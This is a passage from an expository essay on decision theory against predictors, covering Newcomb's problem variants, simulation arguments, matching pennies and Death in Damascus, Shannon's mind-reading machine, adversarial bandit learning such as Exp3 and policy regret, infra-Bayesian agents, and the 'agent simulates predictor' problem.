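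Neal argues that since the agent should take both boxes whichever group she is in, she should also take both when she doesn't know which. The philosopher John Pollock had made the same kind of argument about a gene. He thought anyone who learned which variant she carried should take both boxes, so she shouldn't pay $500 for a test that couldn't change her mind. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replied that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her choice is a sign of what is in the box only beforehand. He said that assuming this difference has no practical importance would beg the question against EDT.

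Ahmed seems right that the argument alone cannot settle the matter. The student who gave up studying reasoned in the same way, and everyone agrees that this reasoning fails when the act causes the result. CDT and EDT differ on whether it also fails when the act is only evidence of the result. The table of groups doesn't show which theory is right about that.

Neal has a more persuasive example, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole city. It polls a sample of the inhabitants and fills everyone's box if most of them take one box, or nobody's if most take both. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which. Suppose a participant thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, the probability that the majority does so too is

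(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and if she takes both, it is 0.2. Under EDT she takes one box, as she would against a predictor that studied her personally and was right 80 percent of the time.

Yet everyone in the city finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours. The one-boxers' usual challenge, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", fails here because the two-boxers are richer. A one-boxer can answer only that taking one box gave her reason to expect that she lived in a rich city. An FDT agent would want to know how many of the people polled reasoned as she does, because her decision procedure would have helped determine the forecast through them.

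If she learned that 80 percent of the city took one box, she would know that her box was full. She would then face the same situation as with the predictor that always forecasts one-boxing, and she would take both boxes under all three theories.

### Accurate for whom?

In these cases, the agent's own probability that the predictor is right can differ from the success rate an outside observer would measure. Neal illustrates this with a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Viger, Hefer and Viger favour one-boxing, but their contestant knew that nearly all her fellow students took both boxes, so she could work out that Cassandra had left the opaque box empty. Once she had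 worked that out, taking the $1,000 was the better choice under EDT as well as CDT. The same would be true for an agent who could compute the prediction in some other way.

Most people know a great deal about themselves that no questionnaire would reveal. Neal calculates that if a participant has a private trait that only a fifth of people share, such as having developed a headache while deliberating, she may have to lower her estimate of the predictor's accuracy from 70 percent to about 56 percent, because its record could be due to its success with everyone else. This large drop would not change an EDT agent's choice, because the box would still be 12 percentage points more likely to be full if she took it alone, and she needs a difference of only a tenth of a point.

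Nobody has built such a predictor, but a 1992 experiment hints that someone could. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people, who had just answered dozens of questions about other games, that a computer program had used their answers to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem. There was no such program, but the researchers later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones, and the stakes were only about a dollar. But a rule needs to be only slightly better than chance for CDT and EDT to disagree.

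### Which theory would a policy-maker teach?

We can also compare the predictors by asking what would happen if everyone chose differently. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who chooses which decision theory a whole population follows, perhaps through education, and wants people to end up with as much money as possible on average. His causal model has arrows from a person's decision theory to both her choice and the prediction. There is no arrow from the choice to the prediction, which comes first.

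Assume that CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. The policy-maker then needs to know one number,

Δ = P(forecast of two boxes if all follow CDT) − P(forecast of two boxes if all follow EDT)

Teaching CDT is better if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 at the usual stakes. The EDT agent has a similar threshold for a − b, but a − b compares people who already choose differently, while Δ measures how much the forecasts would change if people changed how they decide.

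Both predictors have an a − b of 0.8, but Δ is zero for the one that reads genes and 0.8 for the one that follows people's reasoning. Education can't change anyone's genes, so the gene reader would still fill half the boxes. People would average $501,000 if everyone took both boxes and $500,000 if everyone took one. The predictor that follows people's reasoning would detect the change, and one-boxers would average $900,000 against it while two-boxers would average $101,000.

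We can give a causal reason for caring about how the predictor works, without relying on logical dependence. Sjölander says that a predictor which reads eye movements or brain activity may pick up effects of a person's decision theory, whereas age and sex are not among those effects. The timing of the prediction matters too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if a predictor reads a CDT agent's DNA at birth, she has no reason at any later time to commit to one-boxing. If the predictor will study her thinking next week, she has a good causal reason to commit now.

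The comparison doesn't settle what someone already standing in front of the boxes should do. A CDT agent can agree that the policy-maker should teach one-boxing and still take both boxes herself, because the prediction has already been made. She would have to reconsider if she couldn't be sure of that.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

Scott Aaronson and Neal independently gave her a reason for such doubt. Aaronson, a computer scientist, described it in a 2005 blog post and returned to it in a 2013 book. Neal (2006) says in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected.

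The argument begins with a predictor that is right 9,999 times in 10,000. Such a predictor would seem to need a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts and of the room around her, because any memory might surface while she deliberates and sway her choice. In his later paper, Neal adds that her choice could depend on whether her pencil lead breaks during a calculation. If functionalism is true, meaning that what makes a mind conscious is what its parts do and not what they are made of, then the simulated person is conscious too. She has the same thoughts as the real one and sees what appear to be the same two boxes, so the agent can't tell from the inside which of them she is.

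If she is the simulation, her choice comes before the predictor fills the real box and determines what goes into it. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to have the money. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and she should therefore take one box. She doesn't need to be anywhere near 50 percent confident that she is the simulation. If *c* is the probability she gives to it, one-boxing is better when c × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × $1,000, which is true for any c above 1 in 1,001.

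The weakest step in the argument is inferring from the predictor's high accuracy that it uses a simulation. Perfect prediction doesn't always require a copy, as the program that always returned 42 showed, and many people have settled views about Newcomb's problem that a short interview would reveal. If only one person in a thousand wavered enough for a broken pencil to matter, a predictor could be wrong about half of the waverers and still be right 99.95 percent of the time. The argument is stronger for an agent who knows that the predictor is just as reliable about waverers, or that it uses simulations.

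A simulation detailed enough may also be impossible, because under quantum physics an unknown physical state can't be copied exactly without disturbing it. Neal thinks coarser measurements might be enough to create a conscious person very like the participant, but that some of these copies would choose differently from the originals. Nobody knows how far thought depends on details that such measurements would miss.

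The argument can also fail if functionalism is false. If simulations have no experiences, the agent knows that she isn't one, and Neal would then have her take both boxes, as he would if the predictor used statistics. The argument fails too if a simulated person cares only about herself. She will probably stop existing soon after she chooses, whichever choice she makes, so only the case in which she is real would matter to her, and under CDT she would take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference to the real person bizarre in someone who may be that person. This is plausible, but it is a claim about her values, not about the predictor.

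One might also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the agent can't be certain that the forecast has already been made. Neal accepts that people may define the problem to require this certainty. He would then say that Newcomb's problem can't have a nearly perfect predictor, and that the appeal of one-boxing against such a predictor is no evidence for EDT.

Further details of the simulation can change the best policy, though not always by much. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations of the agent, each of which can choose at random, and predicts the majority choice. Neal calculates that the agent does best to take one box with a probability of about 99.98 percent, which earns her an average of eight cents more than always taking one box.

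### Stretching the argument to other predictors

Cooper and colleagues ask how far a CDT agent can apply this reasoning when the predictor is less accurate or doesn't literally simulate her. Their example is a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. It would behave the same way if it tossed a coin, filled the box at random on heads, and used a simulation of the agent to decide on tails. So she might reason as though it did this.

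She then has to decide how likely she is to be the simulation. If the coin lands heads, there is only the real agent, and if it lands tails, there is also a simulation. Some philosophers would give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each and split the half for tails equally between the agent and the simulation, which makes the chance that she is the simulation 1/4. Others would give the three possible positions equal weight, which makes it 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff on both views, by $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second, so at these stakes she doesn't need to settle the dispute.

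For many problems besides this one, Cooper and colleagues find beliefs about being a simulation under which a CDT agent can follow the policy that would have looked best in advance. This requires the prediction to vary smoothly enough with the agent's policy. A predictor that fills the box only if she is at least 50 percent likely to take only that box breaks this condition, because its response jumps at 50 percent. For some problems with jumps of this kind, no reasonable beliefs about who she is will always lead the CDT agent to the best policy.

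A philosophical difficulty comes before the mathematical one. The coin and the simulation reproduce the predictor's statistics, but that doesn't show that the predictor simulates anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves as she does, even if it isn't a literal copy. If she does this for every predictor with a good record, she could conclude that she might be an entry in a gene table, which is hard to believe. If she limits it to predictors that reproduce her reasoning, she again has to know what kind of mechanism she is facing.

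The simulation argument also differs from logical dependence, although both can support taking only one box. In a simulation argument, the agent affects either the prediction or the real choice, and doesn't know which. An agent who follows functional decision theory reasons as if she were fixing both at once, so she doesn't need to ask whether she is real or simulated.

### How much of the mechanism she needs to know

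The agent seldom needs to be sure what kind of predictor she faces. Suppose she follows FDT and thinks that the predictor probably reads her gene, but that with probability *c* it works through her reasoning, as in the table of three predictors. Taking one box costs her $1,000. With probability c, it also raises the chance of the million from 10 percent to 90 percent. One-boxing is therefore better when

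c × 0.8 × $1,000,000 > $1,000

or when c exceeds 1 in 800. She can take both boxes only if she can practically rule out a predictor that follows her reasoning. With $10,000 in the opaque box, the threshold rises to 1 in 8, and it becomes much more useful to know what the predictor does.

A CDT agent who is certain that she isn't a simulation can take both boxes without knowing anything else about the predictor's method. An EDT agent needs to know more, because her choice depends on how likely the opaque box is to be full under each option, given all her evidence. She might learn both probabilities from a detailed record of past games or by playing repeatedly, but she also has to consider whether anything she knows about herself makes her an exception.

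All of these probabilities are the agent's own. Suppose a predictor always forecasts one-boxing, and an EDT agent has good but misleading evidence that it studies her reasoning. She takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Her choice is rational given her evidence, but if she had known the predictor's method, she would have taken both boxes and got $1,001,000. The opposite mistake costs far more. If the predictor does study her reasoning but she believes it always forecasts one-boxing, she takes both boxes and can expect $101,000 instead of $900,000.

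## What can an agent do against a predictor it cannot outguess?

Some predictors gain when they are right, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who has no stake in what the agent wins. A tentacled snake eats if it strikes where the fish turns, and a goalkeeper saves a penalty if he dives the way the striker shoots. An agent may be unable to work out what such an opponent will guess, but she can make her own choice hard to guess.

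### Matching pennies

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. The agent secretly turns a coin to heads or tails while a predictor writes down a guess. If the guess is right, she pays the predictor $1. Otherwise, the predictor pays her $1.

Suppose she shows heads with probability p and the predictor guesses heads with probability q. She wins when the coin and the guess differ, so her chance of winning is

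p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If p is ½, this comes to ½ for every value of q. By tossing a fair coin, she breaks even on average whatever the predictor does, and she doesn't need to know q or how the predictor arrived at it. She can't guarantee herself more, because the predictor could also toss a coin, which would hold her to winning half the rounds on average. Game theorists call the amount each side can guarantee itself the value of the game, which is zero here.

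Any other mixture is riskier. If she shows heads 60 percent of the time and the predictor finds out, it can guess heads every time and win 60 percent of the rounds, which costs her an average of 20 cents a round.

She can announce that she is going to toss a fair coin, and the guarantee still holds. But she has to keep the result of each toss private until the predictor has guessed, because the calculation assumes that the guess is independent of the toss. If she takes her choices from a published table of random digits, or from a computer program whose starting number the predictor knows, the predictor can be right every time and she loses $1 a round. So she does need to know that the predictor can't foresee the draw. This depends on what information it can get, and she can know it without knowing how the predictor reasons.

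### Death in Damascus

In 1976, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a version of the game in which the player's life is at stake. A merchant in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay where he is or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will choose and decided to go there.

The merchant can't settle on a city by reasoning about causes. Once he is convinced that he will either flee to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, he expects Death to be in that city and would rather be in the other.

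Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, give survival a value of 1,000 and the journey a cost of 1:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant stays | 0 | 1,000 |
| Merchant flees | 999 | −1 |

If Death is never wrong and the merchant has to pick a city outright, he dies either way. Under EDT, he should therefore stay and avoid the trip.

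Di Lavore and Román next give the merchant a fair coin. Death knows that he will toss it but can't predict how it will land. The merchant now gets an average of 499.5 whether Death goes to Damascus or Aleppo, so he doesn't need to guess which. (The paper prints 445.5, which doesn't fit its own payoffs.) If Death could foresee how the coin would land, the merchant would die in whichever city it sent him to, and half the time he would also have paid for the journey. His average would be −0.5, slightly worse than staying at home.

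An even coin is right here only because escaping is worth about the same in both cities. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) considers a version in which escaping is worth 10, meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0, and meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5. The merchant can work out from his own payoffs that he should now flee to Aleppo with probability 2/3. He then averages about 6.7 wherever Death goes, whereas with an even coin he would average only 5 if Death went to Damascus.

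### Shannon's mind-reading machine

Without a coin, people tend to fall into habits that even a simple predictor can find. In March 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that detected such habits in a memorandum, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reproduces its main rule. A player moves a lever left or right, and the machine scores a point if it has guessed the direction.

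The machine records whether the player won each of the last two rounds and whether she changed her choice between them, which gives eight possible situations. For each situation, it also records whether she then repeated or changed her choice. If she has done the same thing twice in a situation, the machine predicts that she will do it again. Until it has found such a pattern, it guesses at random.

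Suppose a player wins with left, chooses left again and loses. The last two times she won, repeated her choice and then lost, she switched, so the machine predicts that she will choose right next.

Boing Boing links to a playable version and calls it very difficult to beat. D. W. Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) describes another such machine, built from relays, that also played against people. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* implements both designs and finds that Shannon's simpler machine beat Hagelbarger's.

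Shannon's machine predicts a player's moves using an outcome model with eight entries. It doesn't simulate the player, and it would work the same way on a person, a monkey or another machine. The player can protect herself without knowing about the entries. If she tosses a fair coin for each move, any patterns the machine finds in past tosses won't help it predict the next one, and she wins half the rounds on average.

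To win more than half the rounds, she has to know more. Suppose she knows the machine's rule and keeps her own copy of its eight entries. When an entry shows the same response twice, she can predict the machine's guess, so she does the opposite and wins for certain. This breaks the pattern, so the next time the situation comes up the machine guesses at random and she has an even chance. If she repeats her new response then, the machine has a pattern again, and she can beat it again. In each situation she alternates between a certain win and an even chance, so she wins 75 percent of the rounds. She is now simulating the predictor, and at $1 a round this earns her an average of 50 cents a round more than the coin would.

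Guarding against a predictor and profiting from its mistakes thus require different knowledge:

| Predictor | Wins with a private fair coin | Wins with the best reply | What she needs for the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses heads | 50% | 100% | A record of its guesses |
| Guesses heads 60% of the time, at random | 50% | 60% | A record of its guesses |
| Shannon's machine | 50% | 75% | A running copy of its memory |
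| Knows her policy but can't foresee her draws | 50% | 50% | Only a private coin |

Trying to profit also makes her easier to predict. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock in half of all rounds, and paper and scissors in a quarter each. If she always plays paper at $1 a round, she gains an average of 25 cents. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, she loses $1 every time. She could compromise by playing paper in a fifth of the rounds and choosing evenly among all three moves in the rest. She would then gain an average of 5 cents a round, or lose an average of 20 cents if the opponent switched to scissors. The program that beat KataGo is an extreme example, since it won nearly all its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

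### Learning which action pays

In all these calculations, the agent knew the rules and the payoffs. She can do nearly as well without knowing either if she plays many times. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues imagine a gambler choosing among slot machines whose payouts an adversary has set. The gambler learns only the chosen machine's payout in each round. Auer and colleagues assume only that each reward lies between 0 and 1.

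Their simplest method, Exp3, works as follows for K actions:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, turn the weights into probabilities. Action i gets the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) × wᵢ / (sum of the weights) + γ/K. The small number γ ensures that the agent keeps trying every action occasionally.
3. Draw an action at random with these probabilities, and collect its reward x.
4. Estimate the reward of that action as x/pᵢ, and multiply its weight by e raised to the power γ × (x/pᵢ)/K. Leave the other weights alone, and go back to step 2.

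The division in step 4 corrects for how rarely the agent tries some actions. If she plays scissors one time in twenty and it would always give a reward of 1, her estimate of that reward is 20 in the rounds when she plays it and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true reward of 1.

The agent changes her probabilities only slightly after each round. For rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.014. If she plays rock first and wins, her probability of playing rock again rises only from 33.3 to 33.6 percent, so an opponent can't easily lead her into a habit.

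Learning theorists judge such a method by its regret, here the shortfall against the best single action on the same record. Auer and colleagues prove that over T rounds Exp3's expected regret is at most

2.63 × √(T K ln K)

With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the upper bound on Exp3's expected regret is about 477, or 0.05 a round. With a million rounds, it is about 4,775, or 0.005 a round. "The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem" also proves that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(KT), where K is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds, so Exp3 is close to the best possible.

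The proof doesn't depend on how the rewards are produced. In matching pennies, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Over 10,000 rounds, at least one of the two fixed choices, always heads or always tails, would have won 5,000 or more, whatever the predictor guessed. With two actions, Exp3's expected shortfall against the better fixed choice is at most about 310, so an agent using it wins at least 4,690 rounds on average. This holds even if the predictor studies her past moves and knows she is using Exp3, provided it can't foresee her current draw.

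She can also profit from the predictor's crude mistakes without looking for them. If the predictor guesses heads 60 percent of the time, always showing tails would win about 6,000 rounds, so she can expect to win at least 5,690, compared with 5,000 from flipping a fair coin. But if the predictor alternates between heads and tails, neither fixed action wins more than half the rounds, and the bound does not guarantee that she will do better than the coin.

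To exploit alternation, she has to compare herself with better strategies. Auer and colleagues extend the method to any pool of N strategies, with a regret bound proportional to √(TK ln N). Her pool could contain all 256 rules for whether to repeat or change in each of Shannon's eight situations. One of them, "change after a win and repeat after a loss", beats an alternating predictor every time. Going from two strategies to 256 multiplies ln N by eight, but the regret bound by only about 2.8. The agent ends up doing almost as well as the best rule in the pool without knowing why it works, but she can't exploit a pattern that none of her rules captures.

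### Opponents that hold a grudge

An opponent that reacts to the agent would have produced a different record if she had played differently, so her regret can be low even though she chose badly. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how large her loss can be even when her regret is low.

The opponent picks one of the agent's possible first moves, say heads. If the agent opens with heads, she loses 1 in every later round, whatever she does. If she opens with tails, she never loses anything. If she chooses her first move with a fair coin and plays 10,000 rounds, she loses about 5,000 on average. Yet her regret is zero, because once she has opened with heads, she loses the same amount in each later round whether she plays heads or tails.

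Arora and colleagues propose policy regret as a better measure. It compares her loss with what she would have lost by playing a single action throughout, with the opponent reacting to that action. She would have lost nothing by always playing tails, so her policy regret is about 5,000. They prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent of this kind, because every learner makes some first move with positive probability, and an opponent can punish that move. The learner can discover the grudge only after making the move that triggers it. If she chooses her first move by flipping a private coin, she escapes punishment half the time, whichever of the two moves the opponent punishes.

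A learner can keep its regret low by making things worse for itself. Suppose one action always provokes the opponent into making every action equally bad in the next round. A learner that repeats that action is, as Arora and colleagues put it, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", yet it has almost no regret.

They also describe an opponent that simulates the agent. It runs its own copy of Exp3 on her past moves, works out how likely she is to choose each action next, and sets her loss for each action equal to that probability. If she uses Exp3 with three actions, she drifts towards playing each a third of the time and keeps losing about a third of a unit per round. If she instead repeated one action, the opponent's copy would register a loss for that action each round and give it a lower and lower probability, so her average loss would fall towards zero. She therefore does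 better against this opponent with a policy that its simulation doesn't match.

The outlook is better if the opponent has a short memory. Arora and colleagues have the learner hold each action for a block of rounds, average the losses over the block, and treat the average as the result of a single round. If the opponent reacts only to her last m moves, an earlier action can affect at most the first m rounds of a block, so the average shows fairly accurately what she would get by sticking with the current one. For K actions, the policy regret is then at most about

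(m + 1) × (7K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With three actions, a million rounds and an opponent that remembers one move, the agent should hold each action for about 35 rounds. The bound on her regret is then about 57,000, or 0.057 a round, compared with 0.005 for the ordinary regret of Exp3. She doesn't need to know how the opponent reacts, or even how long its memory is, but she has to play many more rounds to get an equally low bound per round.

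*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) claims that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts. This seems too strong for matching pennies, where low regret guarantees that the agent wins nearly half the rounds, even against an opponent that reacts to everything she does. But in the game with the grudge, low regret guarantees her nothing of value, because the opponent can make every action equally bad.

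### Learning in Newcomb's problem

An opponent that responds to an agent's policy directly, without waiting to see her moves, causes a similar difficulty. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose an experimenter has a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and the experimenter may find that careful driving works better. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and careful driving works less well than it did in the experiment.

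Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the average reward from each act and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. Their version of Newcomb's problem has 10 in the opaque box if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and a further 5 in the transparent box. The predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not its draws, and it forecasts one-boxing with the same probability as the learner one-boxes:

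| Chance that the learner one-boxes | Average reward when it one-boxes | Average reward when it two-boxes | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 (if it ever tried) | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 (if it ever tried) | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing always looks better by 5, so the learner does it more and more often. Meanwhile, its overall reward falls, and it ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

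Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if every act it selects is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove in general that a value-based learner that keeps exploring and has accurate estimates in the long run can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is two-boxing. In Death in Damascus, it is to choose by tossing a fair coin, which is also the best policy. A learner that stops exploring could get stuck on one-boxing, but only because it would never find out that two-boxing seemed to pay more.

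The result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the draw. If it predicted each actual choice with 90 percent accuracy, the learner would average 9 from one-boxing and 6 from two-boxing, and would learn to take one box. Keeping the draw private protects the merchant from Death, but in Newcomb's problem it lets the learner sometimes take both boxes unforeseen, so the learner adopts a policy that earns it less.

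Some learners never settle on a policy. A common type, ε-greedy, nearly always chooses the act with the best estimate and only occasionally tries another, so it can't play an even mixture and therefore can't settle in Death in Damascus. Another type, softmax, gives acts with similar estimates similar probabilities and gradually shifts toward the act with the best estimate. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, softmax reliably learned to flee to Aleppo two-thirds of the time in the version with unequal payoffs, provided this shift was slow enough. They also construct a problem with three acts in which softmax almost certainly never settles.

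In one of their examples, randomizing is a mistake. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the learner, and it values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −10. If the learner always plays rock, so does the opponent, and every game is a draw. If it plays each move with equal probability, it wins a third of the games and loses a third, for an average of −3. An even mixture is good protection against an opponent that tries to beat the learner, but this opponent only copies its probabilities, so the learner does best by being completely predictable. However, always playing rock isn't ratifiable, because the learner would do better to play paper against an opponent that always plays rock. In the experiments, the learners kept changing which act they favoured.

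A learner can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to whole policies. If it one-boxed for many rounds and then two-boxed for many rounds, it would find that one-boxing earned 10 a round and two-boxing earned 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, here one-boxing.

### Planning for the worst case

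An agent who faces a predictor only once can't learn from experience, and she may have no sensible way to assign probabilities to what it will do. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. One response is to list the hypotheses she can't rule out, calculate what each policy would earn on average under each one, and choose the policy whose worst average is highest. In matching pennies, suppose she thinks the predictor will either always guess heads or always guess tails. Choosing either side herself could cost her $1, so she tosses a private coin, which has an expected value of zero under both hypotheses.

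In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent that chooses in this way. Infra-Bayesianism extends Bayesian reasoning to sets of hypotheses, and its update rule keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

In one experiment, the agent chooses between two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, possibly hostile, sets both probabilities in each round. The agent always pulls the second lever because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a round, while the first guarantees only 0.3. At worst, the agent earns 0.3 a round less than the better lever would have paid, whereas always pulling the first lever could earn it 0.5 less. The agent keeps pulling the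 second lever even if the first has been paying more, because an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive to exploit the agent later.

The agent's advantage over Bayesian agents in this experiment depends on which probabilities the Bayesian agents start with. Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme case. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also pull the second lever.

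The agent also faces Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. It takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent and both boxes when the accuracy is lower, the choice with the higher average payoff in each case. Unlike a value-based learner, it compares whole policies and accounts for how each one affects the prediction. Caution does not contribute to this result, because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and has no other hypotheses to guard against.

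The most informative experiment measures what caution costs. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all. In a risky world, the better lever also has some chance of costing the agent 1,000. The worst-case agent assigns no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a definite one. The regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knew everything about the world:

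| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its initial probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs did as well as the worst-case agent when most worlds were risky, and far better when most were safe. Each pull of the poorer lever in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. The worst-case agent did much better only when the Bayesian agent badly misjudged the danger.

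These demonstrations are small, with a handful of hypotheses and no long sequences of connected decisions. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's total regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas Exp3's regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The advice an agent gets depends on her choice of hypotheses as much as on the rule. Suppose the agent in matching pennies adds the hypothesis that the predictor can foresee how her coin will land. Showing heads, showing tails and tossing the coin then all have a worst case of −$1, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer tossing the coin. To get useful advice, she needs grounds for leaving that hypothesis out, such as good evidence that nothing the predictor can observe would reveal the outcome of the toss.

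## Can simulating the predictor leave the agent worse off?

The player who kept a running copy of Shannon's machine won more rounds because the machine wasn't designed to account for being copied. A predictor that foresees that an agent will work out its forecast can allow for this in advance. The agent may then earn less than someone who couldn't have worked it out.

### A weak predictor and a powerful agent

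In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev posted a formal version of this difficulty on an online forum, where people call it "agent simulates predictor". Gary Drescher had described it informally. The predictor in this version of Newcomb's problem is too weak to run a copy of the agent, but it understands roughly how she makes decisions. The trouble develops as follows:

1. The agent has a fast computer and the predictor's program. She runs the program and learns what it forecast.
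2. She now treats the forecast as settled. Taking both boxes then gets her $1,000 more whatever it is, so she takes both.
3. The predictor can't trace her calculations, but it knows that she will make them and that they lead to step 2. It forecasts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

The EDT agent's accurate simulation shows her an empty box, so she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent without the computing power to run the simulation, who knew only that the predictor was reliable, would have taken one box and got $1,000,000. A CDT agent loses nothing by running the simulation, because she was going to take both boxes anyway.

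An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) can still face this problem, even though she chooses her policy before observing anything. If she knew the predictor's program from the start, she can deduce the forecast by thinking alone.

### Two agents that search for proofs

In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, forum contributor orthonormal compares two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent and the predictor both search for mathematical proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms for sets. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

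In the version where the agent gets the $1,000,000, it has the stronger axioms but only enough time for fairly short proofs, while the predictor has the weaker axioms and unlimited time. The agent can prove that it will take one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it will. Since the predictor fills the box when it finds such a proof, the agent can also prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either act yields $1,001,000, so it takes one box. The predictor has time to trace the agent's whole program, so it proves that the agent will take one box and fills the box.

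In the other version, the agent rather than the predictor has unlimited time, so it can trace the predictor's whole search and see whether the opaque box is full. If it is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor quickly proves this, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

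The successful agent knows that the forecast will match its choice, but it chooses without finding out what the forecast is. The other agent finds out the forecast, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor's reasoning in ZFC is sound. In a discussion of the post, one participant noted that two-boxing might therefore be the right choice for this agent, which has no proof that the predictor's axioms are even consistent. He still found it worrying that the agent could prove that one-boxing would yield nothing but not that it would yield $1,000,000.

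### Is the problem fair?

Some people respond that the problem is unfair because it punishes an agent for having a fast computer. Chris Leong asks whether it is a "fair" problem in the title of a post listed in *Agent Simulates Predictor*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. A problem is commonly considered fair if the payoffs depend on what an agent would do and not on how she decides to do it.

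Much of the complaint fails by this standard. An agent who has an equally fast computer but follows a simple rule of always taking one box would get $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can foresee her choice. The predictor penalises a policy of taking both boxes once the forecast is known, and an agent with a fast computer doesn't have to follow that policy.

The complaint is stronger when the predictor's limits affect the payoff. Suppose the predictor can follow only a million steps of reasoning, and it fills the box only when it can confirm that an agent will take one box. One agent takes one box by a simple rule, and another does so after a billion steps of reasoning. The first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, although they differ only in the length of their reasoning.

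A contributor to another forum discussion thought the problem contradicted itself because we let the forecast depend on the agent's choice when we work out the forecast, but hold it fixed when we work out her choice. Someone replied that the predictor is still right about her. This reply seems correct, and the objection points instead to a questionable step in the agent's reasoning, where she assumes that the forecast would have been the same if she had been disposed to take one box.

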